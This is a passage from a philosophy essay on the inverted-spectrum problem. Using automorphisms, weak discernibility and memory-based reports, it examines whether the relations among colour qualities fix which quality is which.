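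The equivalence class [e] of a label e contains every label to which some automorphism maps e. Kleiner shows that only the class has a meaning that people share. In an asymmetrical space each class has one member, so people can refer to every quality individually. In the two-point space a and b belong to the same class, so reports of "a" and "b" convey the same information.

A sequence of labels conveys more than a single label, because a relabelling must apply in the same way to every label in the sequence. The four possible pairs in the two-point space fall into two classes, {(a, a), (b, b)} and {(a, b), (b, a)}. People can therefore tell each other whether two of their experiences had the same quality, but not which quality each had.

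Rudolf Carnap made a similar point in 1928 about a map of a railway network. If the network is symmetrical, there may be two places on it that no scientific method can distinguish. Kleiner adds that even when a class has several members, there is a fact for the person about which one they are experiencing, and that science might try to explain it. The mathematics doesn't support this addition, because it shows what people can communicate through relations, and that result holds whether or not there is a further fact.

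### The square roots of −1

In the philosophy of mathematics, structuralism is the view that numbers are positions in a structure, and that there is no more to a number than its relations to other numbers. John Burgess and Jukka Keränen raised the identity problem for this view. Ketland (2006), in *Structuralism and the identity of indiscernibles*, states the problem as a reduction to absurdity, using the complex numbers. These have the form a + bi, where a and b are real numbers and i is one of the two square roots of −1. The other is −i.

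1. If relations alone make a position what it is, two positions that an automorphism exchanges are the same position.
2. The mapping that sends a + bi to a − bi preserves all sums and products, and it exchanges i with −i.
3. So i = −i. But then 2i = 0, which makes i equal to 0, and the square of 0 is not −1.

The same reasoning has worse consequences elsewhere. Adding one to every integer preserves their order, so by the first premise all integers would be the same number. A perfect colour circle would have only one hue, because any hue can be rotated onto any other. Someone who thinks that relations fix qualities should not accept the premise and then leave it to vision scientists to discover whether there is more than one hue.

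Wenzel (2010), in *Frege, the Complex Numbers, and the Identity of Indiscernibles*, considers placing the complex numbers inside a larger structure, the quaternions, which are a four-dimensional number system. This makes it possible to tell i from −i algebraically, but only by relying on other elements, and a similar problem then arises for the quaternions themselves. Colours might likewise become distinguishable once the structure includes sounds, temperatures and emotions. Adding relations never creates a new symmetry among the colours, because any automorphism of the larger structure that maps colours to colours is also an automorphism of colour space. But it might fail to remove an existing symmetry, for example if red could change places with green while warmth changed places with coolness.

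### Black's spheres

Leibniz held that no two things share all their properties. Black's *The Identity of Indiscernibles* (1952) is a dialogue between a supporter and an opponent of this principle. Its best-known example, quoted in Futility Closet's *Double Talk* (2022), is a universe that contains only two spheres of pure iron, each a mile across, with the same temperature and colour. Whatever is true of one, including its relations to other things, is true of the other. Saying that they are in different places doesn't distinguish them, since nothing else exists from which to specify a place.

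Calling one sphere Castor and the other Pollux does not help either. Leitgeb and Ladyman (2007) recall in *Criteria of Identity and Structuralist Ontology* that one of Black's speakers suggests these names, and the other answers that there must be some way of fixing which sphere each name belongs to. Someone who proposes to call one of two symmetrical colours "red" faces the same problem.

Some philosophers doubt that Black has described two spheres. A 1975 paper, also called *The Identity of Indiscernibles*, objects that asserting there are two isn't enough. In *Back to Black*, Calosi and Varzi's sequel to Black's dialogue, one speaker claims that the universe contains a single sphere in two places at once. The other replies that nothing would distinguish this from a universe with one sphere in one place.

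Redescribing two colours as one seems much harder than redescribing two spheres as one. A sphere could perhaps be some distance from itself if space were strange enough, but distance in a quality space measures dissimilarity, and nothing is dissimilar to itself. This is also why a symmetrical colour space doesn't fold up in the way Rosenthal suggests.

### Weak discernibility

A better reply to the identity problem uses the distance between Black's spheres. Castor is some distance from Pollux, but neither sphere is any distance from itself. Simon Saunders and James Ladyman, who revived an idea of W. V. Quine's, call two things weakly discernible when they stand in a relation that neither bears to itself. Ladyman proposes that structuralists require only that different positions be weakly discernible, not that each have its own description. The numbers i and −i are weakly discernible because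 they add up to 0, and no number except 0 gives 0 when added to itself. The qualities a and b are too, because they lie 1 apart.

Ketland finds this trivial in the case of numbers. The equation x + y = 0 contains an equals sign, so anyone who uses it already has the notion of identity and could have just said that i and −i are not identical. The objection partly applies to colours too. In a quality space, a distance of zero means the qualities are the same, so "more than 0 apart" means only that they are different, though "2 apart" means more than that. Experimenters can also find out whether someone distinguishes two stimuli without first deciding how many qualities the person has, so here the relation provides evidence of difference.

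Button (2006) points out against Ladyman, in *Realistic structuralism's identity crisis*, that other structures contain positions that aren't even weakly discernible. Leitgeb and Ladyman take their examples from graph theory, the mathematics of nodes joined by edges. Two nodes with an edge between them are weakly discernible, because each is joined to the other but not to itself. Without the edge, no relation distinguishes them, but graph theorists still count two nodes. They recognise two unlabelled graphs with exactly two nodes, one with the edge and one without.

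Leitgeb and Ladyman conclude that the distinctness of the nodes is part of the graph's structure and needs no further explanation. Button finds such objects metaphysically suspicious, but Leitgeb and Ladyman reply that they give more weight to mathematical practice than to metaphysicians' suspicions.

Shapiro, in *Identity, indiscernibility, and ante rem structuralism*, also denies that mathematical objects need an informative criterion of identity. He suggests that "i" works like a parameter in a proof. A mathematician who writes "let c be a square root of −1" then draws conclusions about c that hold whichever root it is. Normand (2018), in *Criteria of identity and the hermeneutic goal of ante rem structuralism*, criticises this kind of appeal to mathematical practice. On Normand's reading, the identity problem challenges Shapiro's theory of what mathematical objects are, namely places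 in universals.

An appeal to practice would be even less convincing for colours. A mathematician can study a graph with two unconnected nodes just by specifying it, but we have to investigate how many qualities someone experiences. A defender of structural individuation doesn't need this appeal, because any two colours that a person can tell apart are at least weakly discernible.

### How many, and which

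In the simplified colour solid, moving the most saturated blue to (0, −1, −0.4) makes it slightly lighter, so that it no longer mirrors yellow. The most saturated red, green, yellow and blue, together with white, black and grey, then have only one nontrivial automorphism. It exchanges red with green, so the structure does not distinguish those two positions.

How many qualities are there? The distances settle that there are seven, since every pair lies some distance apart.

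The distances also determine which colour is which for five of them. Grey is the only colour that lies within 1.12 of all the others. Yellow and blue are the farthest apart, and yellow is farther from grey than blue is. White is closer to yellow than black is. The distances don't distinguish red from green, because each lies 1 from grey, 1.50 from yellow, 1.47 from blue, 1.41 from both black and white, and 2 from the other. Caulton and Butterfield would say that red and green are two objects but not two individuals, because they reserve "individual" for something that a description can distinguish from everything else.

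In a full colour space, many more pairs would be indistinguishable in this way, including orange and yellow-green, and purple and blue-green. These ambiguities are linked, because an automorphism that exchanges red with green must also exchange their neighbours, such as orange and yellow-green. In terms of Kleiner's classes, the pair (red, orange) is equivalent to (green, yellow-green) but not to (green, orange). The structure leaves only one binary choice open, and settling it for red would settle it for every other colour.

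Weak discernibility does not help with that question. In *Identity and Discernibility in Philosophy and Logic*, Ladyman, Linnebo and Pettigrew show that weak discernibility corresponds to being distinguishable in a language that has a name for every object. If we give red the name R, the description "2 away from R" is true of green and false of red. But we had to attach the name first, and we could not use the distances to decide where.

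### One possibility or two

Suppose Invert's colour experiences differ from Nonvert's by an exact red–green symmetry f. Are their assignments of qualities to stimuli two different ways a perceiver could be, or two descriptions of the same way?

Physicists and philosophers have faced a similar choice over the hole argument, which goes back to Einstein. General relativity describes a spacetime as a set of points with fields spread over them, and one of these fields determines distances and durations. Given any solution of the equations, we can get another by smoothly rearranging all the fields among the points inside some region (the "hole") and leaving everything outside alone. The two solutions match in everything observable and differ only in which point has which part of the fields. If points have identities of their own, the solutions represent two possibilities, and the theory can't determine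 what happens in the hole even given everything outside it.

Many philosophers avoid this conclusion by saying that the solutions represent the same possibility. *The structural metaphysics of QM and GR* defends a view that fits this response, on which the objects of general relativity have certain relations essentially and have no intrinsic identity. Leitgeb and Ladyman similarly say that exchanging two structurally similar nodes in a graph doesn't produce a new graph.

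The formal parallel with colours is close. Applying f to the qualities but not to the stimuli turns the ordinary assignment into the inverted one and preserves every relation among the qualities. A structuralist can therefore say that the two assignments, like the two solutions, describe the same possibility. Kleiner compares relabelling qualities to changing coordinates in general relativity, but he still thinks there is a fact about which quality a person has.

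But the parallel with spacetime can't persuade anyone who believes in self-contained qualities. Both sides of the spacetime debate can agree that one point is just like another, considered apart from the fields. The two sides of the inversion debate disagree about whether red and green have characters of their own, apart from their relations.

The parallel is more useful for ruling out a compromise, on which the two assignments differ only as a universe would if Castor and Pollux changed places. Simmons's *Fundamental Non-Qualitative Properties* uses being identical to Castor as a standard example of a non-qualitative property, one that distinguishes things even if they are exactly alike in quality. The difference between how red looks and how green looks could hardly be of that kind, so a structuralist does best to say that the two assignments are a single possibility.

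Locke's example involves two people. Each might have the ordinary or the inverted assignment, so there are four combinations.

| What counts as a real difference | Number of possibilities |
|---|---|
| Which quality each stimulus produces, over and above all relations | 4 |
| Relations only, including whether two people's qualities are the same | 2: the two people match, or they are crossed |
| Relations only, and only those within each person | 1 |

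The middle row is surprising because it makes Locke's swap a real possibility without giving qualities any inner nature. Inverting both people at once makes no difference, but inverting only one changes whether the two have the same quality when they see a tomato, just as the pair (a, b) differs from the pair (a, a).

The drawback of this position is that it relies on a relation of sameness between people's qualities that neither person's quality space contains. If a quality's position in a quality space makes it what it is, two people's qualities can be the same only by having matching positions, and a symmetrical space has two equally good ways to match them. The strict form of structural individuation therefore belongs in the last row. It implies that two people with this colour space definitely see the same yellow, but that there is no fact about whether tomatoes look to one person the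 way tomatoes look to the other or the way grass does.

### Is Kleiner's criterion too strict?

Weak discernibility suggests a test that is easier to pass than Kleiner's. On this test, structuralism about a domain is true if any two of its elements are at least weakly discernible. Ketland proves that every structure with only the trivial automorphism passes. If two elements were not even weakly discernible, swapping them and leaving everything else fixed would preserve every relation, so the structure would have a non-trivial automorphism. But passing this test doesn't guarantee passing Kleiner's.

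| Structure | Kleiner's test | Easier test |
|---|---|---|
| The seven colours, with green slightly duller than red | passes | passes |
| The seven colours, with green as vivid as red | fails | passes |
| Two nodes with no edge | fails | fails |

The choice between the tests matters for the argument from symmetry. Its first premise is that two different qualities always differ in their pattern of relations to the other qualities. A defender can replace this with the weaker premise that two different qualities always bear some relation to each other that neither bears to itself. A symmetry between red and green is not a counterexample to the weaker premise. The defender must still accept that relations don't determine which of the two is red, but can add that there is no fact about which one is red.

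This is easy to accept for numbers, since nobody thinks that i has some character of its own that −i lacks, but it is much harder to accept for colours. Black's spheres are exactly alike, whereas red and green are about as unlike as two colours can be, and someone looking at a tomato on a lawn seems to be aware of how each colour looks as well as the contrast between them. A defender can reply that this awareness consists entirely in grasping relations. That may be right, but weak discernibility is no reason to believe it.

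So Kleiner's test is too strict for the claim that relations make qualities different from one another. It seems about right for the stronger claim most structuralists make. Fink and colleagues, for example, hold that stating something's location in a structure is enough to specify what it is. Stating red's location in a symmetrical space would not specify red, because the same statement would be true of green.

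In another respect the test is too lenient. If a group of people are all of different heights, the relation "taller than" gives each of them a unique place in the order, but there is more to a person than that place. Similarly, colour space might have only the trivial automorphism even if every colour also had an inner nature. Kleiner says that if private or intrinsic properties exist, the automorphism group (the set of all automorphisms) is not trivial, but that doesn't follow. A trivial group shows that relations are enough to pick out each quality, but not that each quality consists only of its relations.

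The test is also sensitive to tiny differences. Making green even minutely duller turns structuralism about the seven colours from false to true. *On Automorphism Criteria for Comparing Amounts of Mathematical Structure* (2022) describes a related problem for spacetimes. Criteria based only on automorphisms imply that a spacetime without symmetries has at least as much structure as any other of the same size, although its local structure may be far less rich than it could be.

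One can even pass the test by redefining distance. Kleiner and Ludwig (2024), in *What is a mathematical structure of conscious experience?*, point out that if d(x, y) is a distance between qualities, one can choose any function g that gives each quality a positive number and define a new "distance" as (g(x) + g(y)) × d(x, y). Suppose g is 2 for red and 1 for every other colour in the symmetrical space. Red and green, which were both 1 from grey, are now 3 and 2 from it, so the symmetry has gone, although nobody's experience has changed.

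Kleiner and Ludwig therefore require a structure of experience to correspond to an aspect of experience that changes when, and only when, a variation in experience fails to preserve the structure. The altered distance would meet this condition only if red looked farther from grey than green does. The asymmetries that defenders of structural individuation take from colour science, such as differences in vividness or in the number of distinguishable shades, also count only if they belong to the experiences themselves and not just to the way an experimenter has chosen to measure them.

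## Perceivers with symmetrical colour spaces and qualities unlike ours

The irregularities of human colour space leave two ways to revive the inverted spectrum. One is to imagine perceivers whose colour space is symmetrical. The other is to imagine perceivers whose colour space has the same irregular structure as ours but different qualities. Some philosophers reply to the first that no perceiver could have a symmetrical quality space.

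### Seeing only in greys

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes a 1975 passage in which Sydney Shoemaker takes the first approach. He finds it conceivable that human colours might have allowed an undetectable inversion, and thinks this is enough, whether or not they do. His example is vision in black, white and shades of grey, which he says we know well enough from photographs, films and television. Each shade can change places with the one equally far from middle grey on the other side.

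If lightness runs from −1 (black) to +1 (white), the distance between two greys l and m is |l − m|. The inversion sends them to −l and −m, which are the same distance apart, so the inversion is an automorphism. In the simplified colour solid, exchanging only black and white changes a relation, because white is closer to yellow than black is. That relation does not exist for a perceiver who has no yellow.

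Rosenthal measures the similarity of two qualities by the number of just noticeable differences between the corresponding stimuli. On this measure, any finite row of greys is symmetrical. If a perceiver can distinguish 100 greys, they form a row of 100 places, each one step from the next, and exchanging place k with place 101 − k preserves the number of steps between any two greys. The objection that real greys are unevenly spaced therefore can't matter to Rosenthal. Someone who relies on judgements of larger differences might find the dark half of the row longer than the light half, but Shoemaker could then choose another perceiver whose greys are evenly spaced.

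Adding a relation with a direction, such as *lighter than*, to the distances between greys would break the symmetry, because reversing the row would reverse that relation for every pair. But this doesn't help us detect the inverted person. He learned the word "lighter" from the same snow and coal as everyone else, so he applies it to the same samples, even though they look darker to him. To say that he has the relation backwards, we would need to settle which of two opposite relations is *lighter than*, and this is the same question we faced about black and white.

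Broackes's argument about light and shadow is more promising. The inverted person would see something like a photographic negative, with bright shadows, and people find faces hard to recognise in negatives. But if the visual system works out shapes from shading before the stage that determines how greys look, he would recognise faces as well as anyone.

Black-and-white photographs may also be a poor guide to the experience of someone who has only ever seen greys. A person watching a black-and-white film can still see yellow on other occasions, so the white on the screen is still close to yellow among the colours that person can experience. If the whole structure of these colours fixes each quality, as Fink and colleagues hold, someone who had only ever seen greys would experience different qualities from the film's viewer. A structuralist could therefore agree that black and white are clearly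 different for us, but still say that for the other person there is no fact about which end of the row of greys looks black.

### Block's people

Ned Block imagines perceivers much more like us. He suggests that we may have a basic word for light red but none for light green because of an accident of the human genome. There could be people with visual experience similar or even identical to ours who find it just as natural to name light green. We might even produce them by genetic engineering. Block argues that if the facts that prevent undetectable inversion in humans don't apply to some possible creatures, those creatures are a counterexample to functionalism.

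The philosopher Jonathan Cohen likewise objects that contingent facts about human vision cannot save functionalism. Functionalists say what a mental state is in any creature that has it. If two possible creatures, human or not, had states with the same causal role but different qualities, the role would not determine the quality. The asymmetrical human colour solid shows at most that no two humans are such a pair.

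Structural individuation is open to the same objection, since it is also a claim about what qualities are. A defender could claim only that position fixes quality in human colour vision. But this thesis would be much less interesting, because its truth would depend on details such as how vivid one species finds greens.

Block's example works better against functionalism than against structural individuation. Willingness to name a colour is a disposition, so it belongs to the functional role of an experience. Whether it also reflects relations among qualities depends on its cause. If only a habit of speech keeps people from naming light green, removing the habit would leave colour space as asymmetrical as before. But if people don't name it because light green looks less different from green than pink does from red, then people who named light green and pink equally readily would probably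 have different relations among their qualities, in which case their experience could not be identical to ours.

Testing structural individuation requires changing the colours themselves. We can start from the seven-colour space with the slightly dull green and imagine a population for whom green is as vivid as red. Red–green reversal is exact for this population. If half of its members have the ordinary assignment of qualities to stimuli and the other half have the reversed one, their similarity judgements will not distinguish the two halves.

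Hardin doubts that anyone has coherently described perceivers with a suitably symmetrical colour space. One reason for doubt is that both ways of specifying their qualities face objections. Clark would reject the claim that they have our red and our green with slightly altered relations, because he holds that a quality with different relations is a different quality. If we say only that they have whatever qualities fill the symmetrical arrangement, our description fits both halves of the population equally well, and we can insist that the halves differ only by assuming that a quality is more than its position.

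The doubt seems weakest when the change is small. People already differ in how vivid greens look to them, and it isn't hard to conceive of someone whose greens are slightly more vivid than average. Conceiving of such perceivers gets harder as more of the human asymmetries are removed. Differences in lightness and in the number of distinguishable hues are matters of degree, but warmth may not be. If Campbell is right that colour qualities consist partly of feelings, a red that felt no warmer than green might not be red. But a critic of structural individuation only needs these perceivers to have two different qualities in matching positions, whether or not one of them is red.

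Block and Cohen also need two symmetrical perceivers whose qualities really are exchanged. A structuralist can accept that symmetrical perceivers are possible but deny that any two of them are inverted relative to each other, by regarding the ordinary and reversed assignments of qualities as two descriptions of a single possibility.

### Other qualities in the same places

Palmer's isomorphism constraint applies even to people who have different sets of colour experiences. Behaviour can show that two people's experiences have the same arrangement, but not that the experiences themselves are the same. It can't rule out that one person has colour experiences of a kind that the other never has, or has none at all.

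Suppose that a perceiver called Other has no quality in common with Nonvert. Let g map each of Nonvert's qualities to the one that the same stimulus produces in Other, and suppose that g is an isomorphism, so that the distance between g(x) and g(y) always equals the distance between x and y. In Nonvert, the quality produced by tomatoes is at a distance of 1 from the quality produced by a grey card, and the quality produced by grass is at a distance of 0.9 from it. The distances are the same in Other, although all three qualities are different. Other and Nonvert will choose the same chips as the most vivid, find the same hues unmixed and judge the same pairs to be alike.

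Finding further irregularities in human colour space would not rule out Other, because Other's space would have them too. Asymmetry does guarantee that there is only one way to match the two spaces. Suppose that g and h are both isomorphisms from Nonvert's space to Other's. Going across by g and back by the inverse of h maps Nonvert's space onto itself and preserves every relation, so it is an automorphism. If Nonvert's space has only the trivial automorphism, this round trip leaves every quality where it was, so g and h agree everywhere.

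The simplified colour solid has four automorphisms, so there are four ways to match it to a copy of itself. If the space is asymmetrical, there is only one way, so only one of Other's qualities can correspond to red, but it doesn't follow that this quality is red.

To draw that conclusion, a structuralist must also assume that qualities in corresponding positions of isomorphic spaces are the same quality. This is stronger than the claim that each quality has its own position. House numbers distinguish the houses in a street, but number 7 in one street is a different house from number 7 in the next. On this assumption, a quality, unlike a house, is nothing more than its position.

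The premise conflicts with Rosenthal's own view if it is applied to one quality space at a time. He holds that each sense has its own qualities of duration, because we sense duration only through changes in properties such as sounds and colours, and have to learn early in life to calibrate the senses with one another. If someone can distinguish exactly as many durations by ear as by eye, the two spaces are isomorphic rows. The premise then implies that the shortest click and the shortest flash have the same quality of duration, but on Rosenthal's account their qualities of duration differ.

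Rosenthal could answer that the positions differ once we consider the senses together. In *Qualities and Consciousness*, Rosenthal (2023) proposes that two qualities belong to the same sense if and only if a chain of just noticeable differences leads from one to the other. No such chain connects what we hear with what we see, so the two rows are separate parts of a larger structure.

This larger structure can have symmetries that its parts lack. If Other's tomato quality isn't red, it is presumably unlike red to some degree, and a space of all possible qualities would include that distance. Suppose that each of Nonvert's qualities is at a distance of 5 from each of Other's. If we exchange each of Nonvert's qualities with its counterpart in Other, distances within each set stay the same because g is an isomorphism, and distances between the sets stay the same because they are all 5. The combined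 space is therefore symmetrical, and replacing Nonvert's qualities with Other's amounts to inverting the whole space.

Measurements of human colour space can't exclude this, since humans may have only some of the possible qualities. A structuralist could deny that there is any distance between Nonvert's qualities and Other's unless some perceiver could have both and compare them. But then it would be unclear what it means to suppose that they differ.

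### Rosenthal's appeal to perceptual role

Rosenthal would close the gap differently, by defining a quality by the stimuli it enables a perceiver to pick out. On this definition, the quality Other has when seeing a tomato is the same as Nonvert's. The definition therefore rules out Other, as it does ordinary inversions, whatever the shape of the colour space.

People who believe in undetectable inversion will say that this definition misses how things look. Rosenthal thinks they assume that we can know about qualities only through consciousness, and cites evidence that qualities also operate unconsciously. In an experiment by Diana Raffman, people looked at neighbouring patches whose colours differed too little for them to notice consciously. When they judged two patches to be the same, they adjusted a disc to match them. As the wavelengths of successive patches increased, the disc settings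 changed more or less systematically.

This supports the claim that perceptual role is finer-grained than conscious appearance. It doesn't show that the role determines the appearance, and Rosenthal's own theory separates the two. On that theory, how an experience seems to someone depends on their awareness of its quality, and that awareness can be mistaken. He illustrates this with an experiment in which John Grimes changed pictures while viewers' eyes were moving, and 18% of the viewers missed a prominent change from green to red. Rosenthal thinks that these viewers' perceptions had a red quality while it still seemed to them that they were seeing green.

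If this can happen for a moment, could someone be aware of every red quality as green, and of every green quality as red, from birth? That person would have learned colour words in the usual way and would call tomatoes "red". Rosenthal could reply that, on his view, we are aware of a quality by its relative position in its quality space. Someone who systematically mistook one position for another would make wrong comparisons, unless the mistakes followed a symmetry of the space. On this answer, asymmetry still matters to how colours seem, even though Rosenthal's definition makes it irrelevant to which qualities people have.

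### Kalderon and Hilbert's argument

In *Color and the Inverted Spectrum*, Kalderon and Hilbert (2000) argue that every possible version of the inverted spectrum argument is unsound. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes their claim that "every possible quality space must be asymmetrical". If they are right, Shoemaker's row of greys and the population with the more vivid green are both impossible.

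The reasons lie in their view of colour, which *The Multiply Qualitative* (Kalderon 2007) defends against criticism by Shoemaker. On this view, colours are properties of objects, and their similarities to one another make them the colours they are. The colour similarities that an experience represents determine its quality. These claims suggest the following argument.

1. Two colours with the same pattern of similarities to other colours are the same colour.
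2. Two experiences that represent the same pattern of similarities have the same quality.
3. A non-trivial symmetry of a quality space would exchange two positions with the same pattern of similarities.
4. By 1 and 2, a single colour and a single quality would fill both positions, so there would be only one position and nothing to exchange.

The argument depends on describing the pattern without naming any colours. In the symmetrical seven-colour space, red and green differ in their similarity to green, because red is at distance 2 from green and green is at distance 0 from itself. A structuralist who requires only weak discernibility can therefore reject the first premise.

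Kalderon's account of colour perception gives another reason to doubt it. He holds that objects are similar to one another in indefinitely many ways, and that a perceiver's visual system selects which of these similarities the perceiver can see. He borrows a comparison from the philosopher H. H. Price, in which where I put my hand determines which bun I take from the counter, but my hand doesn't create the bun. For colours, the ordering of the visual system's possible states determines which similarities the system selects.

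Nothing in this account seems to prevent a visual system from having symmetrically ordered states. Imagine a creature with one colour signal, which runs evenly from −1 to +1 and is positive for tomatoes and negative for grass. Reversing its sign preserves every difference between signals. By the first premise, the creature sees a tomato at +1 and a blade of grass at −1 as the same colour. But +1 and −1 are different states, and the creature can use them to sort tomatoes from grass. On Kalderon's view, moreover, the same colour can't belong to different sets of objects. It seems more reasonable to give up the first premise than to declare the creature impossible.

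Shoemaker argues against the idea behind the premise from the opposite direction. Suppose that two perceivers have differently structured colour spaces, but that a colour in one space and a colour in the other belong to exactly the same possible surfaces, lights and transparent solids. It is hard to deny that they are the same colour. Yet its similarities to other colours differ between the two perceivers, so those similarities can't make it the colour it is.

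Kalderon replies that one colour may have several qualitative natures, and that different kinds of perceiver see different natures. The quality of an experience could then depend on the colour seen even when two people see the same colour differently. But this doesn't rule out symmetrical spaces. If a pattern of similarities fixes each qualitative nature, the creature with the single signal raises the same problem for natures as it did for colours.

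### Would a symmetrical space fold?

Rosenthal's argument that a symmetrical quality space would fold over on itself doesn't depend on any theory of what colours are. In *Qualities and Consciousness*, Rosenthal concludes that a creature with such a space could not distinguish stimuli on one side of the axis of symmetry from those on the other.

Suppose a perceiver can distinguish five greys, A to E, in a row. The row is symmetrical about C, so folding it there puts E on A and D on B, which leaves three places. A row of three is also symmetrical and folds to two, and a row of two folds to one. The same happens to a row of any finite length, so if symmetrical spaces folded, nobody whose qualities formed a single row of greys could tell any grey from another.

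Some people have roughly this kind of vision. The vision scientist Knut Nordby, whose autobiography the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites, relied only on the rods of his eyes and saw no colours besides black, white and grey. His experience of lightness may have had more structure than a row of just noticeable differences, but it seems wrong to say that his ability to tell snow from coal depended on that extra structure.

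Another example comes from Rosenthal himself, who argues that vision has qualities of location as well as colour, with their own quality space. If someone can distinguish positions equally finely on the left and the right, as people at least roughly can with both eyes open, their space of visible locations has an axis of symmetry down the middle. If the space folded along that axis, they could not tell a light on the left from a light on the right.

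The folding step would make sense if the experimenter compared only neighbouring stimuli. Suppose the perceiver can tell A from B, B from C, C from D and D from E, but nobody has compared B with D. B and D might look exactly alike even though they differ physically, as some mixtures of wavelengths do. If so, the experimenter has drawn five places for fewer than five qualities, and part of the row is redundant. The experimenter can't infer this from the symmetry of the row, and has to show the perceiver B and D together. If the perceiver can tell them apart, both places must stay, because under Rosenthal's rule discriminable stimuli must produce different qualities.

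Rosenthal could best reply by treating the argument as a proof that symmetrical quality spaces are impossible. If the pattern of relations fixes each quality, A and E are the same quality. But if discriminable stimuli produce different qualities, and the perceiver can tell the corresponding stimuli apart, A and E are different. No perceiver can satisfy both conditions.

This reply is valid, but it gives us reason to doubt its first premise. Whether an organism can tell five greys apart depends on its eyes and nervous system, and it's hard to see how a thesis about the nature of qualities could rule that ability out. If such an organism is possible, then by Rosenthal's rule it has five qualities, and the pattern of relations among them doesn't determine which is which.

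Rosenthal could accommodate this organism in two ways, but both have drawbacks. He notes, following Nelson Goodman, that one sample may be just noticeably different from a second when the second is not just noticeably different from the first. Such a one-way relation could give the row a direction and so break its symmetry. But Rosenthal treats these cases as irregularities of measurement that researchers can correct for, so he can hardly rely on them to distinguish black from white. He could instead include the stimuli, so that the qualities at the two ends of the row differ because one enables the perceiver to recognise snow and the other coal. This keeps the ends distinct, but only by appealing to something outside the quality space.

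Rosenthal refers readers to a 2022 discussion by Clark for more on quality spaces and undetectable inversion. Clark claims that human colour space is a lumpy product of biology. This is easier to defend than the claim that no colour space can be symmetrical, because it requires only that evolution left ours irregular. But it does not rule out symmetrical colour spaces in perceivers with a different biology, so it does not answer Block and Cohen.

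## Colour swaps within one person and the evidence of memory

Even someone with a perfectly symmetrical colour space might notice an overnight inversion, because he could compare how tomatoes look today with how he remembers them looking yesterday. This seems to be a problem for structural individuation, since the swap would leave every relation among his present colours unchanged. But the comparison depends on memory, and a change in memory could lead him to make the same report.

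### From one night to a lifetime

The overnight case comes from Ludwig Wittgenstein, as quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. Someone announces that today he sees everything red as blue and everything blue as red. He says that the glowing coal looks cold and the clear sky looks warm. Wittgenstein thought we would be inclined to believe him, and to say that we know what he means by "red" and "blue" because he has always used the words as we do. But Wittgenstein apparently did not think that two people could differ in this way without behaving differently.

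Shoemaker argues that anyone who accepts the overnight swap must also accept the undetectable difference between people. The encyclopedia sets out the argument, drawn from Shoemaker and Block, in four steps.

1. Someone's colour qualities could change places overnight.
2. If so, he could then relearn his colour words, so that he again calls glowing coals "red", while remembering that they used to look different.
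3. If so, he could next forget how things used to look. He would then behave like someone who had lost those memories but had never had a swap.
4. If so, someone could have the swapped qualities from birth, and nothing in his behaviour would reveal it.

Daniel Dennett and Georges Rey doubt steps 2 and 3. A man who once again uses colour words spontaneously, based on how things look, might reasonably wonder whether he has misremembered the past. Once he has lost those memories too, nothing seems wrong to him, so perhaps his old qualities have come back. David Cole's 1990 paper, as summarised in Simon Fraser University's bibliography, argues that functionalism predicts the old qualities will return once a person has fully adjusted, so only a swap that persisted after full adjustment would count against functionalism.

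The asymmetries of colour space threaten step 3 in a different way. If the swap made grass look more vivid than tomatoes, the man would still judge grass more vivid after forgetting the past. Other philosophers stop at step 4 because they think comparing qualities makes sense only within one person.

### What a report of change reveals

We can model the man's report as a comparison between the quality a tomato produces in him now and a stored trace of the quality tomatoes used to produce. He reports a change if the two differ. Before the night in question, both are red. Overnight, red and green may change places in his experience, in his memory, in both or in neither.

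| What changed | Tomatoes now look | Stored trace | His report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | red | red | no change |
| Experience only | green | red | tomatoes look different |
| Memory only | red | green | tomatoes look different |
| Both | green | green | no change |

A person's report about whether colours have changed shows only whether their present experience still matches their memory. Dennett (1988) makes this point in *Quining Qualia* with two imaginary operations. One inverts the signals early in the visual pathway. The other leaves those signals alone and inverts the connections the patient uses to compare present colours with remembered ones. Both patients wake up and complain that colours have changed, and neither can tell from experience which operation they had.

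Slow changes raise the same problem. Dennett imagines two coffee tasters, Chase and Sanborn, whose job is to keep their company's coffee tasting the same. Both used to love it, and neither does now. Chase says the coffee tastes as it always did but he no longer likes that taste. Sanborn says his preferences are the same but the coffee now tastes different to him. Either could be wrong. The taste may have changed for Chase so gradually that his memory changed with it, and it may have stayed the same for Sanborn while his memory and standards changed.

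Tests would help a little. If Chase can't match coffees he tasted minutes apart, we should not trust his comparison across years, though passing this test would not show that the longer comparison is sound. Dennett thinks facts about the brain would not settle the matter either, because they do not show where, between tasting the coffee and reporting on it, the quality is supposed to appear. He concludes that nothing has all the features philosophers traditionally attribute to qualia, including being directly known by the person who has them.

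One reply is to drop the requirement that people know their own qualities directly. A person can be wrong about whether his weight has changed even though there is a fact about it, and he might be wrong about whether a quality has changed in the same way. Dennett would answer that weight affects scales, but nobody has said what difference it makes which of the two operations a patient had.

### Words as well as memories

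The model leaves out colour words, which matter to the doubts about step 2. Suppose the man's word "red" is linked to a quality, and that this link can flip, as his experience and memory can. What he says then depends on whether the word matches his experience and whether it matches his memory. Flipping all three together changes nothing he says, so any account of which ones have flipped has a rival that fits what he says equally well, in which only the others have flipped.

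| Stage | What the swap account changes | What the rival changes | What he says about tomatoes |
|---|---|---|---|
| After the night | experience | memory and words | they look green and used to look red |
| After relearning | experience and words | memory | they look red and used to look green |
| After amnesia | experience and words, with memory lost | nothing, apart from losing memory | they look red |

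After the night, the swap account is simpler because it needs one change rather than two, but the rival account is simpler after relearning. This may be why Dennett's doubts seem much stronger at step 2 than at step 1.

The man's history partly restores the case for a lasting colour swap. If an observer watched him struggle with colour words for weeks and slowly master them, a change in his memory alone can't explain what happened. The rival explanation also needs his words to have flipped overnight and flipped back with practice, or his experience to have flipped and then flipped back when his memory changed. A single lasting swap followed by ordinary learning fits the same history.

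If colour space is asymmetrical, we can test whether the man's experience has flipped without relying on his memory. Suppose his green is slightly duller than his red, and before the night he wrote down that grass was more like a grey card than tomatoes were. If his experience has flipped, he will now say that tomatoes are more like the card, but if only his memory has flipped, he will still choose grass. The test also distinguishes a case where neither has flipped from one where both have, although he would report no change in either case. It fails when green is exactly as vivid as red, so Dennett's objection applies fully only to symmetrical colour spaces.

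### A drug that swaps pigments

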